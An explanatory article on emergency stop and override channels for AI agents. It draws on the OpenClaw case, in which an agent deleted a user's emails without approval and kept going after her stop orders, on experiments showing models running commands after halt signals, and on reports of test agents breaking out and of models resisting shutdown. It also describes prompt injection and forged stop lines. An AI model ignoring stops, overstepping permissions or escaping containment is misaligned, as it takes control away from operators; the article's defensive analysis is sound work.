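# Reserved Emergency and Override Channels Between AI Agents and Their Operators

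## What an emergency channel is and how a shared one fails

An emergency channel between AI agents and the people in charge of them is a path, or a reserved part of a shared path, that carries only a few kinds of urgent message: a person's order to stop an agent or overrule its instructions, the order that lets it act again, and an agent's alarm to a person. An agent here is a language model that a program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act over many steps. The harness sends the model requests, runs the commands the model generates, and can block or end them. Without an emergency channel, a stop order travels in the same stream as everything else the agent reads. A case from February 2026 illustrates what can happen then.

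Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected her email to OpenClaw. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source harness that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp. The fullest first-hand record in one place is Willison (2026), a weblog post that reproduces Yue's posts on X and her screenshot. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent's commands kept running, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted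 the agent and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, killed the processes by hand. The Indian Express's *When AI agents misfire* reports that the agent had by then trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents both the event and its cause as Yue's account. This caution is appropriate because the press coverage also relies on her posts and screenshots.

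### Two failures with different causes

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the model continues from there. The same instruction had worked for some time on Yue's small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the summary.

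OpenClaw's documentation makes this easy to believe. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, which describes a later version than Yue could have used, the full transcript stays on disk but the model no longer sees it. When the older history is too long for the summariser, the user's older messages get a quarter of the available space, at no more than 2,000 characters each. An optional check then looks for pending requests in the finished summary. If repeated attempts fail the check, the harness stores the best summary it has, and pending requests may drop out of what the model reads. So a condition such as "wait for my approval" can disappear although nobody revoked it. Tom's Hardware noted that a rule in the agent's memory file would have survived, and the agent later wrote one there. But such a rule is still only text that the model reads. A harness that refused every delete command until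 Yue approved it would not have depended on the summary or the file.

Compaction can explain why the deletions began without approval. It is a poor explanation of why they went on after 6:01. Her stop messages were the newest in the conversation, and compaction leaves recent messages intact. (The Indian Express runs the two together when it describes the agent as losing the stop command in compaction.)

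The harness may offer a better explanation. OpenClaw compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases, and a match ends the run without waiting for the model to agree. A code change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows what the list contained before the change: the command "/stop" and six single words, "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The word had to be the whole message, so none of Yue's three orders matched. Under that code, the harness would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as conversation, whereas "stop" alone would have ended the run. The change expanded the list to twenty phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", but in its tests "do not do that" was still meant to have no effect. The release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1, from OpenClaw (2026), include that phrase as a stop too, so all three of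 her orders are now on the list. Neither document mentions Yue, so the connection to her case is an inference, though a fairly safe one, and the version she ran is unknown.

It is less clear what the harness did with Yue's messages after failing to recognise them. Under the current defaults, OpenClaw inserts a message that arrives during a run into that run if it can, and otherwise holds it until the run ends. According to OpenClaw's documentation, even an inserted message does not abort tools that are already running. Preemption, which means interrupting current work for something more urgent, is off by default for ordinary messages; a user who wants it has to choose a setting that makes the newest message abort the current run. So either Yue's orders sat in a queue or the model received them and carried on, and the published evidence does not show which. The agent's later apology does not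 settle the question either. According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the agent wrote that it had remembered the rule and broken it. That fits badly with Yue's explanation, but a model generates such an answer afterwards from the text then in its context, and her complaint may well have put the rule back there.

### Who sends what to whom

Yue was her agent's operator, a person who supervises agents and has the authority to stop or redirect them. She had one agent and could run to it. Suppose instead that a company has 200 agents handling invoices and customer records, and three operators on call who can't run to 200 machines. It also has one message broker, a program that takes in messages from every sender, holds them in queues and delivers them. The company is invented and its numbers are illustrative.

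Emergency messages in such a company travel in several directions. A person can send an agent three kinds: a stop, an order to cease acting, which counts as a pause if a restart is meant to follow; a resume, which lets a stopped agent act again; and an override, an authorised instruction that takes precedence over the agent's current task or a standing restriction. An agent can send a person an alarm, which asks for someone's attention at once. An agent that finds the supplier list corrupted may also need to warn the other agents that pay from it, or to halt a helper, a second agent it started to do part of its task. A server may need to reach an agent that is using it. For example, if a payment service detects that it has been posting every transfer twice, its callers need to stop before a person has woken up.

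Each of these orders takes effect only when a component, called the enforcement point, applies it. The enforcement point may be the harness, a gateway that carries the agent's network traffic, or the service that issues the agent's credentials. In Yue's case it was the operating system of a Mac mini, with her at the keyboard.

### In-band and out-of-band

Her phone and that keyboard illustrate a distinction from telephony. A message is in-band if it passes through the same stream the agent reads for its ordinary work, and out-of-band if it takes a separate path.

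In the American long-distance network of the 1950s and 1960s, exchanges controlled the lines between them with audible tones, sent on the same circuit that carried the callers' voices. A steady tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as idle. A caller could dial a free number and play 2,600 hertz into the mouthpiece, which made the far exchange drop the call and wait for new digits. The caller then played the tones for an expensive number, while the billing equipment at the near end still recorded a free call. Hobbyists built small devices, known as blue boxes, to play these tones. They didn't need to steal the frequencies, because Bell's engineers had published them in the company's technical journal. From 1976 AT&T began to move the control signals to a separate data network between the exchanges, and where it had done so, callers could no longer control the lines by playing tones.

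An agent's ordinary input has the same weakness as the old voice line. Instructions and data arrive in one stream of text, and a web page or email can contain text phrased as an instruction. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which outside content imitates the markers that separate a user's instructions from a tool's output, so that the model treats the attacker's text as a legitimate instruction.

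The comparison is imperfect because a telephone exchange acted on the tone every time, whereas a model can read a genuine stop signal and continue. Moving control signals to a separate network, out of the public's reach, also did not end abuse. The network accepted signals from anyone connected to it without checking who sent them, so attackers who later obtained a connection could redirect calls and text messages.

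Some emergency channels are only partly separate from the ordinary one. OpenClaw's stop word travels through the ordinary chat, but the harness intercepts it before it reaches the model. OpenClaw calls this aborting "out-of-band", which is accurate for the model, but the stop word still depends on the chat service. It fails if the service is down or, as Yue found, perhaps if the message contains an extra word. Even a wholly separate channel can fail if it depends on a machine that the agent can make inaccessible. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that turned a basic security check into a series of firewall changes and service restarts, after which the machine was inaccessible. An operator who could stop the agent only by logging in to that machine remotely would have lost that ability when it was needed.

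### Five ways to fail

A shared path can let an emergency message down in at least five ways.

1. The message waits behind other traffic. At month end an operator sends a stop through the company's broker, and it joins the queue behind 40,000 invoice messages (an illustrative figure). The agent goes on paying the wrong supplier until the queue has cleared.

2. The message is a forgery. Deng and colleagues placed an instruction in a web page, and the OpenClaw agent that retrieved the page followed it in place of the user's request. A forger can also resort to replay, which means recording a genuine order, such as last week's resume, and sending a copy of it as if it were new.

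3. The message arrives and the agent does not obey it. The stop reaches the model as one more paragraph in a long conversation about overdue invoices. The model acknowledges it politely and makes the next payment.

4. The message stops one part and not the rest. In Claude Code, the coding agent made by Anthropic, one key combination cancels the current response and a different one, which the user must press twice, kills the helpers running in the background. An operator who knows only the former may see a quiet screen while the helpers are still editing files.

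5. The messages are so often false or trivial that nobody attends. The company's agents raise 300 alarms a night (illustrative), nearly all of them about missing order numbers. When one agent reports that it has sent customer records to a stranger, the operator on call has already muted the pager.

A fix for one of these failures may not help with another, or may make it worse. A priority queue also delivers forged orders sooner. A signature check blocks forgeries but adds a step that a tired operator can get wrong. The right fix for Yue's problem therefore depends on its cause, which is still unknown. If her messages were waiting, the fix is preemption, but if the model read them and continued, faster delivery would have changed nothing.

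### Why a stop and an override are opposite risks

Emergency stops and overrides that lift a restriction should not have the same protection, because the more harmful mistake is different for each. If the harness rejects a genuine stop, the harm continues, whereas accepting a false one usually just loses the company some work. With an override that permits an agent to delete customer records, accepting a false order is worse because the records are lost, while rejecting a genuine one only causes a delay.

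The stop and the override require very different levels of confidence that an order is genuine. Let *p* be the probability that the order is genuine, *F* the cost of obeying it if it is false, and *R* the cost of refusing it if it is genuine. Obeying has the lower expected cost when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *R*). Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $500 and *R* is $50,000 for the stop. The harness should then obey if the order has even a 1% chance of being genuine. For the override, the values are reversed and the threshold is about 99%.

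A resume command belongs in the same category as an override because it also restores a power to act. Removing a condition like Yue's belongs there too. Only Yue should have been able to lift her restriction, "Don't action until I tell you to", but by her account a summary removed it without an order from anyone.

The figures slightly understate the harm a stop can do. Halting an agent between the two halves of a transfer can leave the accounts wrong, and an attacker who can forge stops at will can keep all 200 agents idle for as long as he likes, so the company's loss isn't limited to a single $500. A low threshold for stops is therefore safe only if the operators can see who sent them and can restart the agents, which takes an order that meets the high threshold.

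## Specifying the signals, the authority to send them and the time allowed

A harness can apply a low threshold to stops and a high one to resumes only if someone has defined both. Before the hypothetical company with 200 agents builds anything, it should write a specification of about one page that lists the signals the emergency channel carries and, for each one, what must be true afterward, who may send it and how long it may take.

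### Seven signals and what each must leave true

A usable definition of a stop describes the state of the world afterwards, in terms that an operator can check without asking the agent. Confirming that the agent received the order is not enough, because it may still not carry it out. One suitable condition is "The payment service has accepted nothing from agent 41 since 14:02:10". For the company's seven signals, the conditions might read as follows.

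| Signal | What must be true once it has taken effect |
|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent makes no more than a stated number of writes per minute. It keeps its task and its permissions. |
| Pause | The agent starts no new tool call. Calls that were running have finished or rolled back. The harness has saved enough for the work to continue later. |
| Stop | The agent and its helpers have ceased to act, with no call left half done. Nothing except a resume can restart them, and that includes schedulers and the agent itself. |
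| Revoke | A named credential no longer works at any service, whoever presents it. |
| Redirect | The old task has ended, and its queued actions are gone, before the new task begins. The agent has gained no permission. |
| Resume | The named agent may act again, within the permissions that the order lists. Actions queued before the stop do not run by themselves. |
| Alarm | A named person has acknowledged the message, or it has passed to the next person by a deadline. |

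A redirect is an override that changes the task. An override that lifts a restriction needs its own entry in the specification. For example, if an override lets an agent delete customer records, the sender should have to state which records and when the permission expires.

A stop halts the agent, whereas revoking a credential removes the access it grants to anyone who holds it. Revocation therefore works even when nobody can find the misbehaving process, but it leaves that process running, perhaps with a second credential and a half-finished job.

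Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "finished or rolled back." An agent that halts between a ledger entry and the matching payment has not stopped safely, so the company has to define a safe state for each kind of work. An invoice is in a safe state when the entry and the payment both exist or neither does. For a merger of two customer records, the originals must be kept until someone has checked the result. The specification also has to allow the agent enough time to reach a safe state.

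### Principle 8 of the Singapore Consensus

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the latest Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, including Summer Yue, in July. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. The eighth, interruptibility, means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so.

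Under the guidance, developers should build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges, so that stopping the agent does not depend on the model's cooperation. They should also let operators redirect an agent without ending the whole workflow, and offer measures ranging from throttling and pausing to isolation and termination. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to work, set the thresholds for using these measures in proportion to the severity of what they have detected. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

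The company is the deployer, and it also controls the environment because it runs its own machines. If it rented its agents from a cloud platform, the contract would have to settle who repairs the damage. The duty to reverse is the easiest to leave out of a specification, because a stop looks complete without it. The company should note beside each kind of write whether anyone can undo it and until when. It can correct a ledger entry at any time and recall a payment perhaps until the bank settles it, but it can never recall an email that contained customer records. Undoing is not on the list of signals, since it may take days and considerable judgement. A stop should still leave a complete enough record of the agent's actions for someone to undo them later.

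Bengio and colleagues support Principle 8 with published frameworks and policies from companies and institutes. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework has a "containment ladder" that runs from limiting the rate of tool calls to an irreversible kill switch, and a Google Cloud review proposes bundling an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. This evidence mostly shows that many organisations favour the same design, and it doesn't establish how often a containment ladder halts a real agent in time. The guidance also leaves each deployer to set its own thresholds.

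### A budget of 100 seconds

Suppose a corrupted supplier list causes all 200 agents to write wrong bank details into the accounts. The figures that follow are illustrative. Each agent makes one write every 2 seconds. The company's monitor takes 60 seconds to detect the problem, the operator takes 30 seconds to decide, and the stop takes 1 second to arrive and 9 more to halt every agent. In those 100 seconds, each agent makes 50 wrong writes, leaving the company with 10,000 to correct. At one minute each, the corrections take about 167 hours of work.

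In general, *n* agents that each make *r* writes per second produce

*W* = *nr*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄)

wrong writes, where the four times are those for detection, decision, delivery and effect. Here *nr* is 100 writes per second. A second costs the same 100 writes at whichever stage the company loses it, so the company should look for the stage where a second is cheapest to save and where there are many to be had.

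Detection accounts for 6,000 of the writes, the decision for 3,000, taking effect for 900 and delivery for 100. Halving the detection time saves 3,000 writes. Making delivery instantaneous saves 100, so a team that spends a month on a faster messaging system has worked on 1% of the problem. Delivery has to be dependable far more than it has to be fast. (The figure of one second does assume that the stop isn't waiting behind the month-end invoices. If it is, delivery can become the longest stage of all.)

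The decision is the stage most likely to overrun. If the operator is asleep and needs ten minutes to wake, log in and understand the alarm, the total rises to 670 seconds and 67,000 wrong writes. According to a weblog post by Alex Goryachev, OpenAI told Congress on 2 September 2026 that its process gives researchers and security engineers 30 minutes to verify whether an alert is legitimate. At the invented company's rate of work, a 30-minute decision would mean 187,000 wrong writes. OpenAI's alerts are very different, and half an hour may be reasonable for them, but the arithmetic helps to explain why the company says it is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026).

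The invented company can gain most of the benefit of an automatic pause with a less drastic measure. Suppose the monitor sends a throttle with its alarm, cutting each agent to a tenth of its normal rate. The throttle takes effect at 70 seconds, while the operator is still deciding. If the operator then orders a stop, it takes effect at 100 seconds as before, but the agents make only 300 writes in the last 30 seconds instead of 3,000. The total falls from 10,000 to 7,300. An automatic pause would have reduced it to 7,000, only 300 fewer, but a false alarm would then have stopped all 200 agents instead of slowing them for about half a minute.

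Neither measure affects the first 60 seconds. No improvement to the channel can prevent those 6,000 writes, because they happen before anyone knows there is anything to stop. Only a better monitor, or limits the company set in advance, can prevent them.

### Who may order a stop

Four parties might want to halt one of the company's agents, and their powers differ. The user, in this case the accounts clerk who gave the agent its task, can end that task. The deployer, through its three operators, can halt any or all of the agents and revoke their credentials. The firm that provides the model can refuse requests from the company's account. That would leave all 200 agents without a model at once, but the provider cannot see which transfers are half complete and cannot reverse a payment. A regulator normally cannot halt an agent directly and must order someone else to do it.

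Since a mistaken stop of a single agent does little harm, the company can let almost anyone order one. But permission alone may not be enough. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of an escalator, which has a red button that anybody may press. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. Every rider was allowed to press the button, but it was nobody's job among them to do so. The company's page should therefore state who may send each signal, which person must send it, and what evidence requires them to.

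Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University, argues that existing legal mechanisms for stopping agents do not match the way agents work. Several parties each control part of an agentic system. If one of them halts its own part, the rest can carry on, and the agents may find a way around the order. The phrase "kill switch" is therefore misleading, because it suggests one device and one person with the right to use it. Perez treats stopping as an institutional practice that requires deciding what someone can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts.

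His opening case shows that the authority to order a stop does not guarantee the capacity to carry it out as ordered. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore them until 1 July. Similarly, a company that wants to be able to stop only the agents that pay foreign suppliers must build a way to identify them before an emergency.

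Perez then tests the argument on about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, he finds no stop at all. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems.

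The 80% figure needs careful handling because a collection of harms leaves out stops that came early enough to prevent any harm, and because the coding relies on language models' judgements about what could have happened. The finding about agents is more useful to the company. It is also plausible on other grounds, since a firm already has every right to halt its own software. If it fails to do so, the order probably couldn't reach everything that was running or make it comply. Beside each signal in the specification, the company should therefore name a person with the authority to send it and the component that can apply it. If either space is empty, the company has found one of Perez's mismatches.

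### Laws and bills

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to provide a stop. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the first group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the second.

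Agents that process invoices are probably not high-risk in this sense, though an agent that used the customer records to decide who gets credit could be. Even where Article 14 applies, it leaves many details unspecified. Perez complains that such requirements seldom specify who may stop the system, when, what counts as a safe state or who is responsible if nobody acts. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume, so the law is unlikely to supply a company's specification soon.

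The United States has no federal law of this kind, but the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create one. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Lieu's office says in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a private company to shut down an AI model or tool, and would require developers to maintain the technical capability for a shutdown. According to Alex Goryachev, the department could issue the order only after a "covered incident". He reported in early September that the bill was with the House Committee on Homeland Security.

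In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith concludes that the bill doesn't cover ordinary deployers, because it sets a threshold of $500 million in gross revenue from the covered technology in the preceding year. An opinion piece in CyberScoop criticizes the draft of a kill-switch bill for exempting incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during such testing, when agents in an OpenAI test broke out and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

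California has proposed going further. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch, and an expert panel's recommendations followed on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. These are recommendations for legislation, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until 7 December.

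It is unclear whether such powers would work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully use the bluntest method, cutting the electricity, quickly. They also note that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. They think current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers even the question of who should decide unsettled.

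These bills make it more likely that the invented company will lose its model without warning because a government has ordered the provider to withdraw it, though none of them specifies what the company should build. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* advises firms to make sure their business processes can survive such an event. The specification should treat the withdrawal as a stop sent by someone outside the company. The harness alone must then bring the agents' half-finished work to a safe state, because the model is no longer available.

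### The case against broad stops

Some people think this discussion puts the emphasis in the wrong place. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, argued in an essay of 23 November 2026 that safety comes from engineering systems so that outcomes stay under control whatever runs inside them (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches*). He wrote that nobody relies on the emergency brake as the main protection on the road (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*). An agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

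Garman recommends controls that AWS sells. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout says AWS can give an agent an identity and restrict its access, but customers who buy infrastructure and its security controls from one provider still need ways to test whether the controls work. Garman's order of importance is still sound, because permissions and isolation are already in force during the first 60 seconds of the time budget, when no stop can help. For example, an agent that cannot change bank details would make none of the 10,000 wrong writes.

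Permissions also have a limit. An invoice agent has to be able to pay invoices, so a payment to the wrong supplier on a corrupted list passes every permission check. Garman's upper bound would not have helped Yue either, because she was fully entitled to delete her own email. Only the stricter kind of permission, which requires her approval for each deletion, would have helped. Operators still need an emergency channel that works, even if they seldom use it.

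A second objection is that a stop can itself do damage. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive of the software firm ThoughtSpot observes that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure. Shutting them all down because one agent misbehaves would do more harm than the incident. This is correct, and it can sharply raise the threshold from the preceding section. That threshold was about 1%, assuming for illustration that a mistaken stop costs $500 and refusing a genuine one costs $50,000. If the only available stop halts all 200 agents, a mistaken stop costs $100,000. With a single agent at fault, the threshold rises to about 67%, and an operator who reasons correctly will hesitate while the wrong payments go out. If all 200 agents are at fault, refusing also does 200 times as much harm, and the threshold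 falls back to about 1%.

So a broad stop is the right response to a broad fault, but a company that has no narrow stop will use the broad one too late. The ThoughtSpot executive's remedy is to revoke one system's access and leave everything else running, which is a revocation with a narrow scope in the terms defined above. He is probably right that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented the year's best-known containment failures, but a stop is meant to end an incident that has already begun. Hugging Face ended the July intrusion with its own defences, without knowing where it came from.

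In *AI Kill Switches*, a paper published on 12 November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji describe switches that exist at many levels and can be narrow or broad at each one. A network operator can block one address or many, and an infrastructure owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. The person with technical control over a switch may not be the system's developer or owner. Anyone who orders a stop therefore needs to know where the incident originates, which measure will halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Helen Toner, the center's executive director, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that emergency overrides at several layers can each deal with some problems, but no single switch can deal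 with all of them.

### Graded stops for the company

The operators will not have time to work through those questions during an incident, so the company answers them in advance. Its choices might look like this.

| What the operator or monitor sees | First signal and its scope | Who may send it | Who may undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent writes at an unusual rate | Throttle that agent | The monitor, the user or any operator | Any operator |
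| One agent pays a wrong supplier | Stop that agent and its helpers | The user or any operator | An operator who has seen the cause |
| A credential turns up where it should not | Revoke that credential | Any operator | The owner of the credential service, by issuing a new one |
| Many agents write the same wrong bank details | Throttle all agents at once, then pause those that write to supplier accounts | The monitor for the throttle, any operator for the pause | An operator, once someone has restored the list |
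| Harm is spreading and nobody knows why | Stop all 200 agents | Any operator | The head of operations |

Every order that restores a power needs proof of the sender's identity, and the page should say so, whatever method the company later chooses.

The company also needs a rule for when a narrow stop fails. A stop takes 10 seconds to be delivered and take effect. If the payment service still accepts requests from the agent after that time, the harness should widen the stop to the next scope without waiting for a new decision. Trying the narrow stop first allows about 5 extra writes when one agent is at fault, but nearly 1,000 when the fault is in something all 200 agents share. An operator who sees the same error from several agents at once should therefore start with the wider scope.

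## Choosing a path inside or outside the agent's messages

A stop order can reach one of the company's agents by at least five paths, listed here from nearest the model to farthest. An operator can write a message in the conversation, put text into a tool's output, have the harness end the loop, have a gateway or credential service cut the agent's access, or switch off the machine. The first two work only if the model reads the order and complies. The other three work whether or not it complies, but the component that carries out the stop has less information about the work it is interrupting.

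| Path | What it needs | When it acts | What it leaves running | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the conversation | A model that reads the order and obeys it | At the model's next turn | Tool calls under way, and helpers | A model that carries on, or other text that contradicts the order |
| Text in a tool's output | The same, and a tool that shows the model the text | When the tool next returns a result | The same | A model that skims the output for data, or distrusts orders it finds there |
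| Interceptor in the harness | Control of the program that runs the agent | Before the next tool call | A command that has already started | Work outside the loop, such as a script the agent has scheduled |
| Cut at the gateway or credential service | All traffic through the gateway, and a separate identity for each agent | At the next request, or when the credential expires | The agent's process, and whatever it can do on its own machine | A second route or a second credential |
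| Cut of compute or power | Someone who controls the machine | Within seconds for a virtual machine, after a journey for a locked room | Requests that other services have accepted, and helpers elsewhere | Automatic restart, or backup power |

### How long a message waits for the model

The harness passes an operator's message to the model only in its next request, which it sends after the model has finished its current response and any tool calls in that response have run. If the model reasons at length, the message can therefore wait for minutes. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* that GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes more than six minutes on average to solve a problem from a coding benchmark. They could not test closed models in the same way because the providers' interfaces do not accept new information while a model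 is reasoning.

The harm comes when the wait ends and the harness runs tool calls that the model chose before it saw the order. The wait itself is harmless, since the agent writes nothing while the model reasons. A harness can prevent the harm by closing the request and discarding the response, but that already stops the agent, so the message is no longer needed.

### What models do when a server asks them to stop

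*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026), a single-author preprint, provides the most direct evidence on whether models obey. It proposes the Recuse Signal, which a server can use to ask an agent to keep out or stop work. The signal is modeled on robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated crawlers to leave certain pages alone, and it also relies on voluntary compliance. The server sends it through an existing channel, such as the banner shown at remote login or a database notice.

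The signal is a machine-readable line followed by a notice in plain English. The line gives the name and version of the standard, a directive and some parameters, as in `RECUSE/0.2 halt; reason=operator-request`. Other parameters can give a scope, a contact, an expiry time and an identifier for the audit log. Three directives apply when an agent connects: "deny" means withdraw, "throttle" means go slowly, and "warn" means take note and proceed. The fourth, "halt", is for an agent already at work. The agent must issue no further commands except the smallest step needed to leave the system in a safe state, must not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue, and should report what it has done. An unreadable directive counts as "deny".

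Most of the models complied with a denial shown at login. Munirathinam asked agents to check the free disk space on a server whose login banner carried a "deny". Their credentials worked, so the banner was the only obstacle. In the larger of two such tests, with 20 trials per model, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Together, the four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, or 82.5%. In most trials, a fifth model, the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, produced garbled output and never connected. It registered the banner in only three trials and went ahead in all of them.

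A sentence in the prompt could undo the refusal. In the smaller test, when the agent was told in its instructions that the owner had authorised the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Code still refused. GPT-4o may well have been right if the claim was true, but anyone who can write to the agent can make the same claim, so a refusal that can be undone this way is weak protection.

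The "throttle" result matters more to the company, whose specification uses a throttle to limit wrong writes while an operator is deciding. No model slowed down measurably, but the test had little room to show an effect. Gemini, for example, needed only one command in 19 of 20 trials even without the signal. Still, the company has no reason to expect a model to slow down on request, so it should have the harness or the gateway count the writes. It can't rely on agents to pass on warnings either, since no agent that received a "warn" in 100 trials mentioned it to the operator.

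In the "halt" experiment, the agents had a longer job, a health check that covered a server's disk, memory, load and busiest processes and ended with a summary. Munirathinam delivered the halt after the first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini stopped in any of the 40 trials. They never mentioned the halt when it was in the tool output (0 of 20). They always mentioned it when it was in the conversation (20 of 20), but only after running the two or three remaining commands. Putting the halt in the conversation made these models notice it but not obey it, and Yue's agent may have treated her orders the same way.

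By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same task and a halt in the tool output, stopped in 16 of 20 trials and mentioned the halt in 19. Munirathinam concludes that cooperation is weaker during a task than at the door, but Gemini cooperated less often at the door, in 11 of 20 trials. That difference could be chance with so few trials, but GPT-4o-mini's drop from 20 of 20 at the door to 0 of 20 during the task could not. A company therefore can't infer how a model will respond to a halt from how it behaves at the door.

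In the last experiment, an interceptor scanned every tool result for the Recuse line and, if it found one, ended the loop before the model's next turn, so stopping did not depend on the model. Across six models on a simulated task, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt, with no actions afterward, and none of the 60 runs without one. Without the interceptor, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs and carried out 195 actions after the halt. Gemini accounted for 20 of those 28 stops. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs.

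As Munirathinam acknowledges, the 120 of 120 result reflects the program's design rather than the models' behavior. The program was written to end the loop when it sees the line, so the experiment only confirms that the code handles six models' ways of calling tools. The 28 of 120 result does reflect the models' behavior, but it rests on 20 trials per model, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The tasks were also harmless and nearly complete. An agent that takes two more readings and then reports the halt might be finishing up, and the same model might stop at once if the remaining steps were payments. It might also keep going, so a company with invoices to pay should find out before an incident.

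Another weakness of the interceptor, as Munirathinam tested it, is that it reacts to the line in any tool result, so a supplier could halt an invoice agent by putting the line in an invoice. The company's harness should receive operators' stops over a separate connection and check for one before each tool call. For a stop from a server, such as the payment service that posts transfers twice, the standard offers a safer form, an HTTP response header, which text in an invoice can't imitate because the header is separate from the content.

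### Changing the goal is a different test

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how six models, up to Claude Opus 4.5, handle interruptions. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on websites such as a map, a forum and a shop. By default, 60% of the way through a task, the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. These are redirects in the company's terms, and none is an order to stop. When the user added a requirement, Opus 4.5 reached the new goal in about 55% of tasks and Mistral Large 3 in about 23%. The comparison runs left out the new requirement, so we can't tell from these figures whether a model failed because it didn't take in the change or because the task was hard.

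In one of the failures, a user asked whether walking or driving to a university would be quicker, then changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer described the old route. An invoice agent could likewise acknowledge a supplier's new account number and still pay the old account. This is why the company's definition of a redirect requires the harness to clear the old task's queued actions before the new task begins.

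Neither study measures how the most capable recent models respond to an order to stop. The company should look for such a test in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes test results for a new model. If it finds none, it has to run its own test, using its own harness and tasks that resemble its invoice work. It should repeat the test whenever it changes models, because the six models in Munirathinam's last experiment ranged from stopping in none of 20 runs to stopping in all 20. Other research has found that some models actively resist a shutdown to finish a task.

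### Trained obedience or enforcement

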